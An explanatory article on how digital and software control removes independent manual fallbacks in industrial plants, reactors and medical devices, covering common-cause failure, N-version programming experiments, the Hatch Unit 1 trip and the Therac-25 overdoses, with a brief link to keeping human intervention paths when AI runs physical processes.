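# How digital control removes independent manual fallbacks, and how to keep them when AI takes over control

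## Control layers, fallback paths and the ways a fallback is lost

A manual fallback is a way of stopping or running a machine by hand when its usual control system has failed. Examples include the wheel on top of a valve, a needle gauge on a pipe, and a breaker switch that a technician can throw on the spot. These were once the ordinary way to work the machine, and they became fallbacks when automatic controllers, and later networked computers, took over the everyday work. Since then, many owners have removed them, wired them through the computers they back up, or neglected them for so long that nobody can use them. Manual fallbacks also matter for AI, because a person who wants to stop an AI system that runs a physical process needs a way to act that does not go through that system.

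Computers that control physical equipment are generally called operational technology, or OT. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies the term to programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, such as factory controls, building automation, transport systems and electronic door locks. The control layer is everything between a decision and the machine that carries it out, whether that is a steel rod or a network that spans a country.

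### Opening a valve by hand

Suppose a tank that supplies water to some process must be kept about half full. The US Department of Energy's *Process Controls*, a training text for nuclear facilities, uses a similar tank to divide control into four jobs: measurement, comparison, computation and correction. In a plant with gauges and handwheels, the gauge measures the level and a person does the rest. She compares the reading with the level she wants, judges how far the supply valve should open, and turns the wheel. The control layer is a few kilograms of metal parts. The wheel turns the valve's stem, sometimes through gears, and the stem moves the disk that lets water through. On some valves the stem rises as the valve opens, so she can see whether the valve moved.

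GlobalSpec's *Condensed Handbook of Measurement and Control, 3rd Edition* rates the quality of hand control as poor by today's standards and very dependent on the operator's experience. Part of the trouble is that processes store energy and resist change, so the effect of turning a wheel shows up late. The Department of Energy notes that such lags make control much harder. A large plant also has more gauges than its staff can watch.

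So plants automated the loop, which did not require a computer. A transmitter on the tank measures the water level and sends a signal, for example as air pressure, to a controller. The controller compares the signal with the set point, the value the operator has chosen, and sends its own signal to an actuator, the device that moves the valve. In one common type of actuator, air pushes a rubber diaphragm against a spring, and the valve stem moves with the diaphragm. The water level changes, the transmitter measures the new level, and the loop repeats.

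According to the Department of Energy, an operator must be able to take over if the control system fails. The control panel in the department's training text has a switch for this, which lets either the controller or a manual knob set the valve. Before switching over, the operator selects a balance position, in which a meter shows the difference between the two outputs, and turns the knob until the needle centres. Otherwise the valve could jump, which can upset the process and damage the valve.

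This kind of manual control lets the operator decide in place of the controller, but the knob's signal still travels along the same line to the same actuator, so the knob is useless if the line fails. A motor-driven valve can have a stronger fallback. The operator uses a clutch lever to disconnect the motor from the gears, then turns the stem with a handwheel, which works even when the signal line has failed.

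### Opening the same valve through software

In a newer plant, the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged industrial computer near the tank. The operator may be a hundred kilometres away, at a screen called a human-machine interface. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system lets her monitor and control distant equipment from one room.

She clicks on the valve's symbol to open it. The click goes to a control server, which sends a command by telephone line, radio, cable or satellite to the PLC, and the PLC switches on the valve's motor. A limit switch cuts the motor when the valve is fully open, and a position detector reports to the PLC. The server collects the report the next time it polls the site (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as example intervals), and the symbol changes colour.

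Most days she does none of this. She chooses a set point and the PLC holds the level by itself, in cycles lasting from milliseconds to minutes. When she looks at the screen, she sees a valve position reported through a series of devices. In a handbook on valves, the Department of Energy (1993) distinguishes this kind of remote indication from local indication, such as a pointer on the valve itself, and notes that some valves have no indicator.

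Dangerous processes often have further protection. An interlock physically or logically blocks an action unless set conditions hold. For example, it can keep a heater off while the tank is empty. A safety instrumented system is a separate controller, with sensors and actuators, used only to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. NIST reports that these systems historically had no connection to the rest of the control system, but that some newer products combine the two. A relief valve is much simpler because the pressure of the fluid pushes it open, without outside power or a signal.

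Plant owners had good reasons to build this longer chain. NIST attributes the change to improvements in cost and performance. Automatic controllers provide speed, consistency and synchronisation that people cannot reliably match, and they also save labour, according to GlobalSpec's handbook. SCADA lets operators in one room run a pipeline or a water network whose sites would otherwise each need a crew. Shared data cables avoid the need for a separate wire to every sensor.

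The drawback is harder to see at the time of purchase. The former cybersecurity researcher Nathan Marx, in *Is Digital Always Better?*, argues that an error on one networked computer can bring down others, even when none of them is connected to the outside world. Analog devices that do the same jobs have fewer ways to affect each other. Marx bases the argument on the theory of complex systems and gives no failure rates that would show how large the risk is.

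### What a fallback path consists of

A fallback path is a second way to sense, decide and act on a process when the normal control layer fails. If its purpose is to let a person stop, override or replace an automatic controller, it is also an intervention path. It is tempting to identify the path with its one visible object, the wheel or the red button. But a wheel does nothing until somebody knows that it needs turning, knows which way and how far, and is standing next to it. The path is a chain, and for the tank it looks like this:

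| Link | Normal path through SCADA | Fallback at the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Level transmitter, data link, screen | Gauge on the tank |
| Decision | PLC program, with an operator supervising | Operator on the spot |
| Command | Click, server, radio link, PLC output | The operator's hand |
| Actuation | Electric motor turning the stem | Handwheel turning the same stem |
| Power | Electricity at every step | Muscle |
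| People | One operator for many sites | A trained person at each site, and a way to get there |

Both paths end at the same stem, so neither works if rust has seized it. Engineers therefore have to define independence relative to a given failure, with two paths being independent if that failure cannot disable both. The handwheel still works when a server crashes, but not when the valve jams. Some plants also provide for a jammed valve. The instrumentation text *Control Valve Actuators* shows a control valve with three hand valves around it, two to shut off the flow through it and one to let the flow bypass it.

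Redundancy means having more than one part that can do the same job, such as a second PLC of the same model. A PLC and a handwheel also provide diversity, because they work by different means and one flaw is less likely to affect both. The difference matters most when someone attacks the system. NIST observes that SCADA systems usually have plenty of redundancy, but that it may not be enough against a malicious attack.

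NIST also sorts the non-digital parts of a plant into three groups, which supply different links of the chain. Analog displays and alarms supply sensing. Hand valves and physical breaker switches supply actuation. Regulators, governors and relief valves sense and act without a person, but only in the one way they were built to. A plant that keeps its handwheels but scraps its gauges therefore has only part of a fallback, because its operators would have to turn the wheels without readings.

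### Stopping safely and carrying on

How much of the chain a machine needs depends on what should happen when control fails. A lift should stop. The Washington Administrative Code (2018), the state's body of regulations, requires lift brakes that engage mechanically and release electrically. Electric current holds the brake off, so a power cut puts it on, leaving the passengers stuck but unhurt. A machine is called fail-safe if it goes to a harmless state, usually a stop, when it fails.

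IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces fail-safe design to railway signals of the late nineteenth century, which showed "stop" when a wire broke. It distinguishes fail-safe design from redundancy, since a backup part does not guarantee that a failure ends harmlessly. Many valves use a spring to fail safely. When the air supply fails, the spring drives the valve fully open or fully closed, whichever the designer judged safer, such as open for cooling water and closed for fuel. *Valve Failure Modes* explains that electrically driven valves typically stay where they were when the power failed, whether or not that position is safe.

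An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its critical systems have to be fail-operational, meaning that they continue to work after a failure. Under Law Insider's *Fail-operational flight control system definition*, such a system can still complete the approach, the flare (raising the nose just before touchdown) and the landing automatically if something fails below the alert height, a set height late in the approach. After that failure, the system counts as fail-passive, so a further failure would leave the landing to the pilot.

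One aircraft can contain both kinds of system. Kitplanes' *FOFUS*, an article on aircraft design, treats radio communication as a case for fail-safe design, because a pilot can survive without talking to anyone and the flight rules already specify what to do if communication is lost. For navigation, by contrast, an aircraft that needs one receiver can carry two and keep flying if one fails.

For a fail-safe machine, the intervention path can be just a switch that cuts the power and takes almost no skill to use. A fail-operational machine needs every link in the table for as long as the failure lasts. Water supplies and hospital ventilators are much more like the aircraft, which has to keep working, than the lift, which can safely stop.

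### Three ways to lose a fallback

An owner can remove the path. A waterworks replaces its old valves with motor-driven ones that have no handwheel.

A manual fallback can be lost when an owner reroutes it through the software it is meant to back up. For example, a factory might replace a stop button that cut the motor's power supply with an identical-looking one that sends a message to the PLC. By-wire control, which replaces a mechanical or hydraulic link with electrical signals, can cause the same problem in vehicles and ships, depending on what else the signal has to pass through.

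A fallback can also decay while its equipment stays in place. For example, a valve may still have its handwheel, but the wheel has rusted solid and the last person who turned it retired six years ago.

Removal is the easiest of these to notice, because comparing the old and new drawings shows that a part is missing. Rerouting is harder to notice because the button looks the same, stays in the same place, and still stops the motor in every test where the PLC is working. Decay may not show in the drawings at all.

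SBA Research's *The Limits to Digitalization* (2022), a set of slides from a research centre in Vienna, describes removal and decay together: owners decommission analog fallbacks or stop maintaining them. It attributes this to cost, short-term thinking and the absence of any rule that requires otherwise. It also mentions suppliers who no longer sell analog equipment or spare parts. Decay can then turn into removal, because a broken gauge cannot be replaced. The slides give examples but no count, so they don't show how common any of this is. Their economic point is still a good one. Keeping equipment that is already paid for costs much less than rebuilding it in an emergency, as the security expert Dan Geer, whom they quote, has argued.

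All three can lead to a sustained condition in which operators cannot issue any commands, even after the interference has ended. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, defines this condition in its entry *Loss of Control* (2020).

### Five conditions for a usable fallback

A fallback path works only if it meets all of the following conditions at once for the failure that has happened. For example, even a well-designed handwheel is useless if nobody is available to turn it.

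1. The path shares no failed part with the main one. Otherwise a common-cause failure, a single fault or attack that disables several parts that should back each other up, takes both. The shared part is often something dull. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and intelligence agency, lists login services, clocks, storage and backup systems among the things that OT tends to share with office networks.

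2. The command reaches the actuator. The knob on the control panel fails this condition when the signal line is down, however firmly the operator turns it.

3. Someone can reach the path in time. NIST warns that hand controls may require operators to travel to a remote site and that people may respond more slowly than automatic controls. Whether that matters depends on the process. A tank that takes six hours to overflow allows for a drive; a turbine that is running too fast does not.

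4. Operators can see the process, and there are enough of them. Numbers matter more the longer the failure lasts. The Australian Signals Directorate tells infrastructure operators that physically cutting vital systems off from other networks is likely to trigger manual processes, and that they must consider how to work that way for an extended period. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wants plans for isolated operation lasting "weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reported in May 2026. A crew that can cover one night by staying late cannot cover two months.

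5. The operators still have the skill. SBA Research asks whether staff retain enough knowledge and confidence to do things the old way, and concludes that they need regular exercises. The American agency likewise advises operators to practise the transition to manual control before they need it.

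## When two control paths are independent

A backup is useful only if it still works after the main system has failed. A backup that survives a power cut may be useless against a software bug, so two control paths can be called independent only relative to a named failure.

In the water tank example, a PLC holds the level, and the owner wants a backup. One option is a second PLC of the same model that reads the same level transmitter and uses the same network. Another is a handwheel on the valve and a gauge on the tank.

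| Failure | Second PLC of the same model | Handwheel and gauge |
|---|---|---|
| The main PLC burns out | Works | Works |
| The site loses power | Fails, unless it has its own supply | Works |
| A flood of traffic jams the network | Probably fails | Works |
| The program mishandles a rare reading | Fails | Works |
| The level transmitter sticks | Fails | Works |
| Nobody has greased the valve for years and it seizes | Fails | Fails |
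| The designer chose too small a valve | Fails | Fails |
| A storm blocks the road to the tank | Works | Fails |

The second PLC provides redundancy without diversity, so it protects against a burnt-out unit, the failure people tend to think of first, and not much else. The handwheel would still work after more of the listed failures, but only if somebody can get to it. We therefore learn very little from an owner's report that "there is a backup" unless we also know whether the two paths share power, a network, software, sensors, maintenance, or a designer.

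Shared maintenance and design are easy to miss because they don't appear on a wiring diagram. A crew that follows one wrong procedure can damage both paths. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

Knight and Leveson use the statistical definition of independence, under which two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. A backup does not meet this definition if it is more likely to fail when the main system has failed. The definition combines all causes of failure, weighted by how often they occur, whereas the table takes them one at a time. An engineer needs the table to find the parts the two systems share, and the statistics to judge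 how much those parts matter.

### The beta-factor model

A channel is one complete path from sensor to actuator. Suppose two channels each have probability p of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is p². With p = 0.001, that is one in a million.

The beta-factor model corrects this figure for shared causes. It divides a channel's failures into a fraction β whose cause disables both channels, and a remaining fraction 1 − β whose cause affects that channel alone. Both channels can then be down because a shared cause has struck, which has probability βp, or because each has failed separately, which has probability (1 − β)p for each channel and the square of that for the pair. Adding the two gives:

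P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose that p is still 0.001 and that one failure in ten has a shared cause, so β = 0.1. The shared term is 0.0001 and the separate term is 0.00000081. Both channels then fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as we would calculate by multiplying p by itself.

| β | Both channels fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 demands |
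| 0.001 | 500,000 demands |
| 0.01 | 91,000 demands |
| 0.1 | 9,900 demands |
| 1 | 1,000 demands |

Even a β of 0.001, at which only one failure in a thousand has a shared cause, doubles the risk of total failure. At β = 0.1, nearly all of the risk comes from shared causes, so a third channel of the same kind reduces it by less than 1% if the shared cause disables that channel too. A different kind of channel, which lowers β, can reduce it far more.

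β is hard to estimate because failures that take out both channels are rare in a well-run plant. An engineer may have little data for choosing between 0.01 and 0.1, and the choice changes the result about ninefold. This simple version of the model also gives both channels the same p, which doesn't suit a PLC paired with a handwheel. And it averages over all demands, although the event that creates the need for a backup may also disable it. For example, a storm can cut power to the pumps and flood the road the operator would take to reach them.

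The most serious omission is deliberate attack. Engineers estimate β from accidental failures, but attackers look for the parts that both paths share. A network switch or login service that has caused one joint failure in twenty years may be the first thing they try, and a low β offers no protection once they control it. They can also quietly disable the backup and attack the main system later. Redundancy may therefore not be enough against a malicious attack, as NIST warns. The table of named failures is more useful than the formula here, because it shows which parts an attacker could take over to disable both paths.

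### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software fails because of bugs rather than wear. If a program mishandles some input, every copy of it will too, so a second computer running the same program does not protect against its bugs.

N-version programming is meant to make redundant programs fail independently. Several people or teams write separate programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter selects the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. Its supporters expected the programs to contain different mistakes, so that two good programs would be very unlikely to fail on the same input.

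Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The specification, which originally came from an aerospace company, was for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks them against a set of mostly geometric conditions, and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and gave them 15 sets of inputs with correct answers for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

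The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. For each input they compared 241 results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and they counted any discrepancy as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

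Some pairs were much worse than others. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from California, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures in a million tests would have been 0.3, but they failed together 323 times. As a backup for program 8, program 20 would have failed every time it was needed. Other pairs never failed together. Averaged over all 351 possible pairs, the published counts correspond to a β of about 0.02, but a real system uses one particular pair, which could be much worse than the average.

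Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. More than one programmer considered only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. Neither mistake was caused by the specification. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch unusual mistakes but miss common misconceptions.

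### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had not tested N-version programming as UCLA practised it. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a process with explicit diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules to isolate the teams. The critics regarded the 27 programs as a casual classroom exercise, too small and too lightly tested to support a conclusion.

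In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had isolated their programmers as UCLA had, and that some of theirs were also 3,000 miles apart. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities in their experiment. Their programs were short, but so were UCLA's. UCLA's Pascal version had about 1,300 lines, while a medium-sized program in industry had 50,000 to 100,000. They agreed that professional programmers might give different results, but saw no obvious reason to expect fewer joint failures. Their most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as other participants.

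The critics also had a competing result from a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages. Researchers had removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count. A voter compares outputs, and very different faults can make two programs give wrong outputs for the same input. They had seen this in their own programs, sometimes with faults in unrelated parts of the code. They found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested whether failures were independent. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

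A further experiment largely settles the narrow question. David Eckhardt of NASA led a group that tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the group also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently, and its members included John Kelly, one of the critics. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the group's report, points out that redundant hardware benefits because failures caused by physical wear are independent, and that this benefit does not automatically extend to software.

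The critics still had a point, because voting did reduce failures. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, a single program failed on average about seven times in 10,000, while a vote among three failed about four times in 100,000, some 17 times less often. In the NASA data, the improvement was about thirtyfold. But if Knight and Leveson's programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed roughly once in a million times instead of once in 25,000. They concluded that designers should not calculate the method's reliability by multiplying the programs' failure rates, but did not dismiss the method as worthless.

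That leaves open whether better methods could produce programs that fail independently, and tests may never settle this for the most critical systems. Knight and Leveson note that the US aviation regulator's standard for critical systems is in practice at most one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

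### Backing up software with software

A second program is most useful when a disagreement between the two can trigger a safe response that needs neither program. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals and any difference between them turns the lights red. On the Airbus A310, two programs run the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that help the wing produce lift at low speed. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects, and the crew has procedures for flying and landing without it.

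Comparing the two programs' outputs catches a mistake in one program, but not a mistake that both make in the same way, because the outputs still agree. The trains then get a green light when they should stop. A relief valve does not have this weakness because it needs no program.

Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. Lower cost does not stop the versions from sharing faults. Knight and Leveson found that programs written by 27 people with different educations still shared about half of their faults. Programs written by one language model may share more, because they all have the same author. The same concern applies when one AI model serves several functions in a plant.

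### Diversity in nuclear reactor protection

Nuclear engineers have had to take shared failures seriously because a reactor must be able to shut down even when much else has gone wrong. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how American plants approached the problem as they moved from analog to digital equipment.

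Nuclear reactors are designed with defence in depth: several layers of protection, each meant to cope with the failure of the one before. Ordinary control systems keep pressure, temperature and water level within range. If they fail, a separate protection system shuts the reactor down (a trip, or scram) and starts any cooling it needs. The safety analysis usually does not rely on the ordinary controls, so the protection system must be adequate without them.

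Protection systems generally share no hardware or software with the controls, and they have their own power supplies, cooling water and even air conditioning. Sensors are a partial exception, because the two systems may share some of them if they meet the quality requirements for safety equipment. Sharing is risky because a faulty pressure sensor could cause the controls to raise the pressure and also prevent a protection channel from detecting the rise.

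Protection systems typically have four parallel channels, and any two can trip the reactor. One broken channel can therefore neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one, and technicians can test a channel while the plant runs. If each channel fails once in a thousand demands and the failures are independent, three or more fail together about four times in a billion demands, leaving too few to trip the reactor. But if all four run the same software, one bug can disable them all. If shared causes like this account for a tenth of each channel's failures (β = 0.1), all four fail together once in 10,000 demands, about 25,000 times as often. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why having four channels does not protect against a bug they all share.

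Control paths have to work in different ways to be independent. American reactors can stop the chain reaction either by inserting control rods or by injecting a dissolved substance that absorbs neutrons. An accident should also produce at least two different warning signals. For example, if coolant stops flowing through the reactor, both the outlet temperature and the pressure rise, so the system can still shut the reactor down even if a fault affects how it handles temperature.

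The National Research Council's illustration of a modern digital plant also includes independent manual trips that bypass every microprocessor-based system. Engineers call this diverse manual actuation, and it lets operators shut down the reactor even if all the digital channels contain the same bug.

US federal law sets only very general requirements for instruments and controls in such designs. These requirements, the General Design Criteria, were written before nuclear plants used digital equipment. The NRC fills in the detail through regulatory guides and other documents. The guides are not mandatory, but following them gives a company a basis on which the NRC will accept its proposal. The National Research Council estimated that safety-grade equipment could cost ten times as much as its commercial equivalent, which helps explain why few waterworks build this way.

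### The shutdown of Hatch Unit 1

A reactor trip at the Edwin I. Hatch plant in Georgia tested this separation on 23 April 2026. NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 24, 2026* (2026) gives the outline that the plant's owner reported within hours. Unit 1 was at full power when the valves that control steam to the main turbine closed over about a minute, for reasons then unknown. Steam backed up, the pressure in the reactor rose, and the reactor tripped automatically at 14:08. All systems responded normally after the trip, and nobody was hurt.

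*When digital communications became safety-critical* (Iadonisi, 2026), written with the control-system engineer Joe Weiss, later gave a likely explanation, citing an NRC inspection report of 16 July. About 40 minutes before the trip, staff had replaced a failed network switch, a device that directs data between computers, in the turbine control system. Rapid Spanning Tree, a protocol that prevents messages from circulating endlessly when a network contains a loop, was turned off on the new switch. Without it, a loop formed and repeated messages flooded the network.

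The flood overwhelmed the turbine controller's communications, and the valves closed. The flood also slowed or froze the turbine displays and degraded the alarms in the control room. According to Iadonisi, the operators therefore did not notice the moving valves and rising pressure in time to intervene. No attacker was involved, and apparently nobody had adequately tested the new switch's configuration.

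The turbine controls and the operators' view of them both needed the same network, so they were not independent with respect to this failure, even though a diagram might show a controller and a person watching it as two layers of protection. The trip system was independent of the failure. It detected the high pressure and shut down the reactor while the turbine displays were still malfunctioning.

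A manual trip that avoids every computer is of little use if operators see no reason to press it. Iadonisi recommends independent monitoring of important readings, with sensor data that travels outside the affected network. At Hatch, a separate pressure gauge with its own alarm could have removed the shared part. It might not have changed the outcome, because the operators would have had only about a minute before the valves closed to notice the alarm, work out what was wrong and act.

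The Browns Ferry nuclear plant had similar trouble before Hatch did. In August 2006, two water recirculation pumps failed at its Unit 3, and The Washington Post (2008) reported that a flood of data on the plant's internal control network had locked up the controllers of both. A second pump helps if a bearing wears out in the first, but it didn't help here because both pumps relied on the same network. Iadonisi lists the shutdown that followed as manual, so the operators still had enough information to act and a way to do it.

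## Hardware safeguards replaced by software

The operators at Hatch would have had about a minute to intervene. Some machines can do fatal harm in less than a second, before anyone can reach a stop button, so they need an automatic safeguard. Engineers traditionally built this safeguard as an interlock made of mechanical stops, switches and relays (switches worked by an electric current), separate from the machine's controls. When computers took over the controls, software could do the same checks, and some manufacturers left out the separate hardware.

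An interlock works without an operator, so it is not a manual fallback. But it needs to be independent for the same reason a manual fallback does, and manual intervention often depends on it, because people can investigate a fault and take over only if something else has already stopped the harm.

### The Therac machines

The best-known case of software replacing hardware safeguards is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) brought to market in late 1982. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the machine's history from lawsuits and regulators' files.

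The Therac-25 accelerates electrons to destroy tumours. It treats shallow tissue with the electrons themselves and deeper tissue with X-rays, which it produces by firing the electrons at a target. A cone-shaped filter evens out the X-rays but absorbs most of them, so X-ray treatment needs a much stronger beam. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam's path.

| Turntable position | Equipment in the path | Beam current |
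|---|---|---|
| Electron | Magnets that spread the beam | Low |
| X-ray | Target and filter | About 100 times higher |
| Field light | Mirror, for aiming with ordinary light | None |

The main danger is a strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

AECL had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. Both were older CGR designs with a minicomputer added for convenience. They could run without the computer and kept their hardware interlocks. The Therac-20, which also offered both kinds of treatment, had independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam.

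AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of the older hardware. Three small switches sent the turntable's position to the computer, and software controlled whether the beam could come on. According to *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (Huff, 2003), computer control let operators set up the machine faster, talk more with patients and treat more of them each day.

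One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from Therac-6 code. In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It estimated a four-in-a-billion chance that the computer would select the wrong mode, but Leveson and Turner found no justification for the number.

### Six overdoses

AECL installed eleven of the machines, which gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation).

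| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Skin grafts; survived with minor disability |
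| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Died three weeks later |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April |

The first Tyler accident shows how little the operator could have done. She typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, noticed the mistake, corrected it and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain. The screen showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. The actual dose was enormous, but it registered as tiny because the beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured it.

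The machine also classed the problem as a "treatment pause", which an operator could clear by pressing one key. Operators did this routinely. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator was outside the shielded room and could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She pressed the key, and the beam hit him again as he was getting up to find help.

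Later simulations suggested that the overdose took less than a second. The first dose was over before the operator had anything to react to, so no display or stop button could have prevented it, but an accurate display could have prevented the second. At Hamilton, the screen showed "no dose" after the first attempt, and the operator there tried four more times.

### The fast edit

The Tyler accidents came from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which simultaneous tasks happen to finish. Leveson and Turner explain it from AECL's own account to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which leaves some questions open. The sequence was roughly this:

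1. The operator enters "x" and moves the cursor to the bottom of the form. The keyboard program marks the entry as complete.
2. A second routine looks up the beam settings for X-rays and starts to set the machine's bending magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
3. The operator moves back up, changes "x" to "e", and returns to the bottom before the eight seconds are over.
4. The routine should notice the edit and start again. But it checks for edits only while a particular flag is set, and it clears that flag after the first of several short delays. It misses any edit made and finished after that.
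5. A third program reads the new entry and moves the turntable to the electron position.
6. The screen shows an electron treatment and "beam ready", but the beam settings are still those for X-rays.

No part of the software compared the turntable's position with the beam settings. The fault was hard to find because it appeared only when somebody typed quickly. AECL's engineers spent a day at Tyler after the first accident and could not reproduce the fault. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator and practiced at the keyboard until they could produce it at will.

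AECL then wrote to clinics, telling them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open. The FDA found the letter inadequate because it did not describe the defect or the danger.

### The counter that returned to zero

The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. While the operator prepares a treatment, a routine runs several hundred times and adds one to a counter on each pass. The software must check the turntable before allowing the beam unless the counter is zero.

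The counter occupied one byte of memory, which holds numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 brought it back to zero, so the software skipped the check on every 256th pass. In January 1987 the operator had put the turntable in the field-light position to align the patient. He apparently gave the command to continue exactly when the counter was at zero. The beam came on at full energy with only a mirror in its path.

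AECL corrected this by setting the variable to a constant instead of adding to it. The fix was easy once somebody knew about the problem, but thousands of hours of use had not revealed it.

A separate position sensor might have prevented this accident. An independent consultant had recommended one after the Hamilton overdose in 1985, and Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL to install an independent interlock. AECL instead blamed a faulty switch, changed the switch logic, and announced that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. Staff at Yakima later cited that figure to explain why they had not suspected the machine when their first patient developed burns.

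A turntable sensor alone would probably not have prevented the Tyler accidents, though, because the turntable was in the position shown on the screen but the beam was wrong. Protection against both faults required a device that measured the beam itself.

### The same fault in the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, looked for the same problem in the centre's Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students started using the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. Borger found that the students made unusual edits at the console, and that certain sequences of edits triggered the bug behind the Tyler accidents and blew the fuses.

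On the Therac-20, the same software fault was only a nuisance, because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The comparison with the Therac-25 is close to a natural experiment, since both machines had the fault and the one that kept its hardware protection injured nobody. The machines differed in other ways too, so the comparison is not perfect, but the blown fuses show that the protective circuits worked.

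The interlocks also hid the fault. According to Huff, AECL's analysts assumed that the software was sound partly because the older machines had run it for years without detectable errors. But those machines had interlocks that prevented errors from hurting anyone, so their record was evidence for the software and the interlocks together. AECL used it to justify relying on the software alone. Checking how often a backup has acted before removing it would help show whether it really "has never been needed".

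### The single-pulse shutdown

In February 1987, American and Canadian authorities had AECL tell clinics to stop routine use of the Therac-25. An FDA official wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not possibly find every way the software could fail. The agency therefore demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable as well as software corrections.

AECL's final plan also included a hardware single-pulse shutdown. The accelerator delivers its beam in pulses, and the old software cut the power only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The new circuit board compares each pulse with a fixed threshold and blocks the next one if the reading is too high. This check does not depend on the mode the operator chose, the position of the turntable or what the program is doing, so it can protect patients from bugs that nobody has found.

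Huff reports no further accidents with the refitted machines. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the circuit helped, because there were only eleven machines and AECL changed dozens of other things at the same time. Leveson and Turner reject any single explanation for the accidents, and also blame poor software practice, overconfident risk estimates and a company that did not follow up reports of injuries. But they conclude that manufacturers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control.

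Not all manufacturers took this advice. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) reports that software still often replaces hardware backups and interlocks in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons, and often controls the hardware that remains. She also calls the FDA's later regulation of medical software weak. Her article is evidence that the practice continues, but she gives no counts from which to estimate how common it is.

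Leveson also argues that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, not from coding errors like those in the Therac-25. This limits what better programming can achieve, because a program can meet its specification exactly and still be dangerous if whoever wrote the specification overlooked a situation. Proving that the code matches the specification would not help in that case, but an independent limit on the beam would, provided that its designer did not overlook the same situation.

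### Safety instrumented systems and Triton

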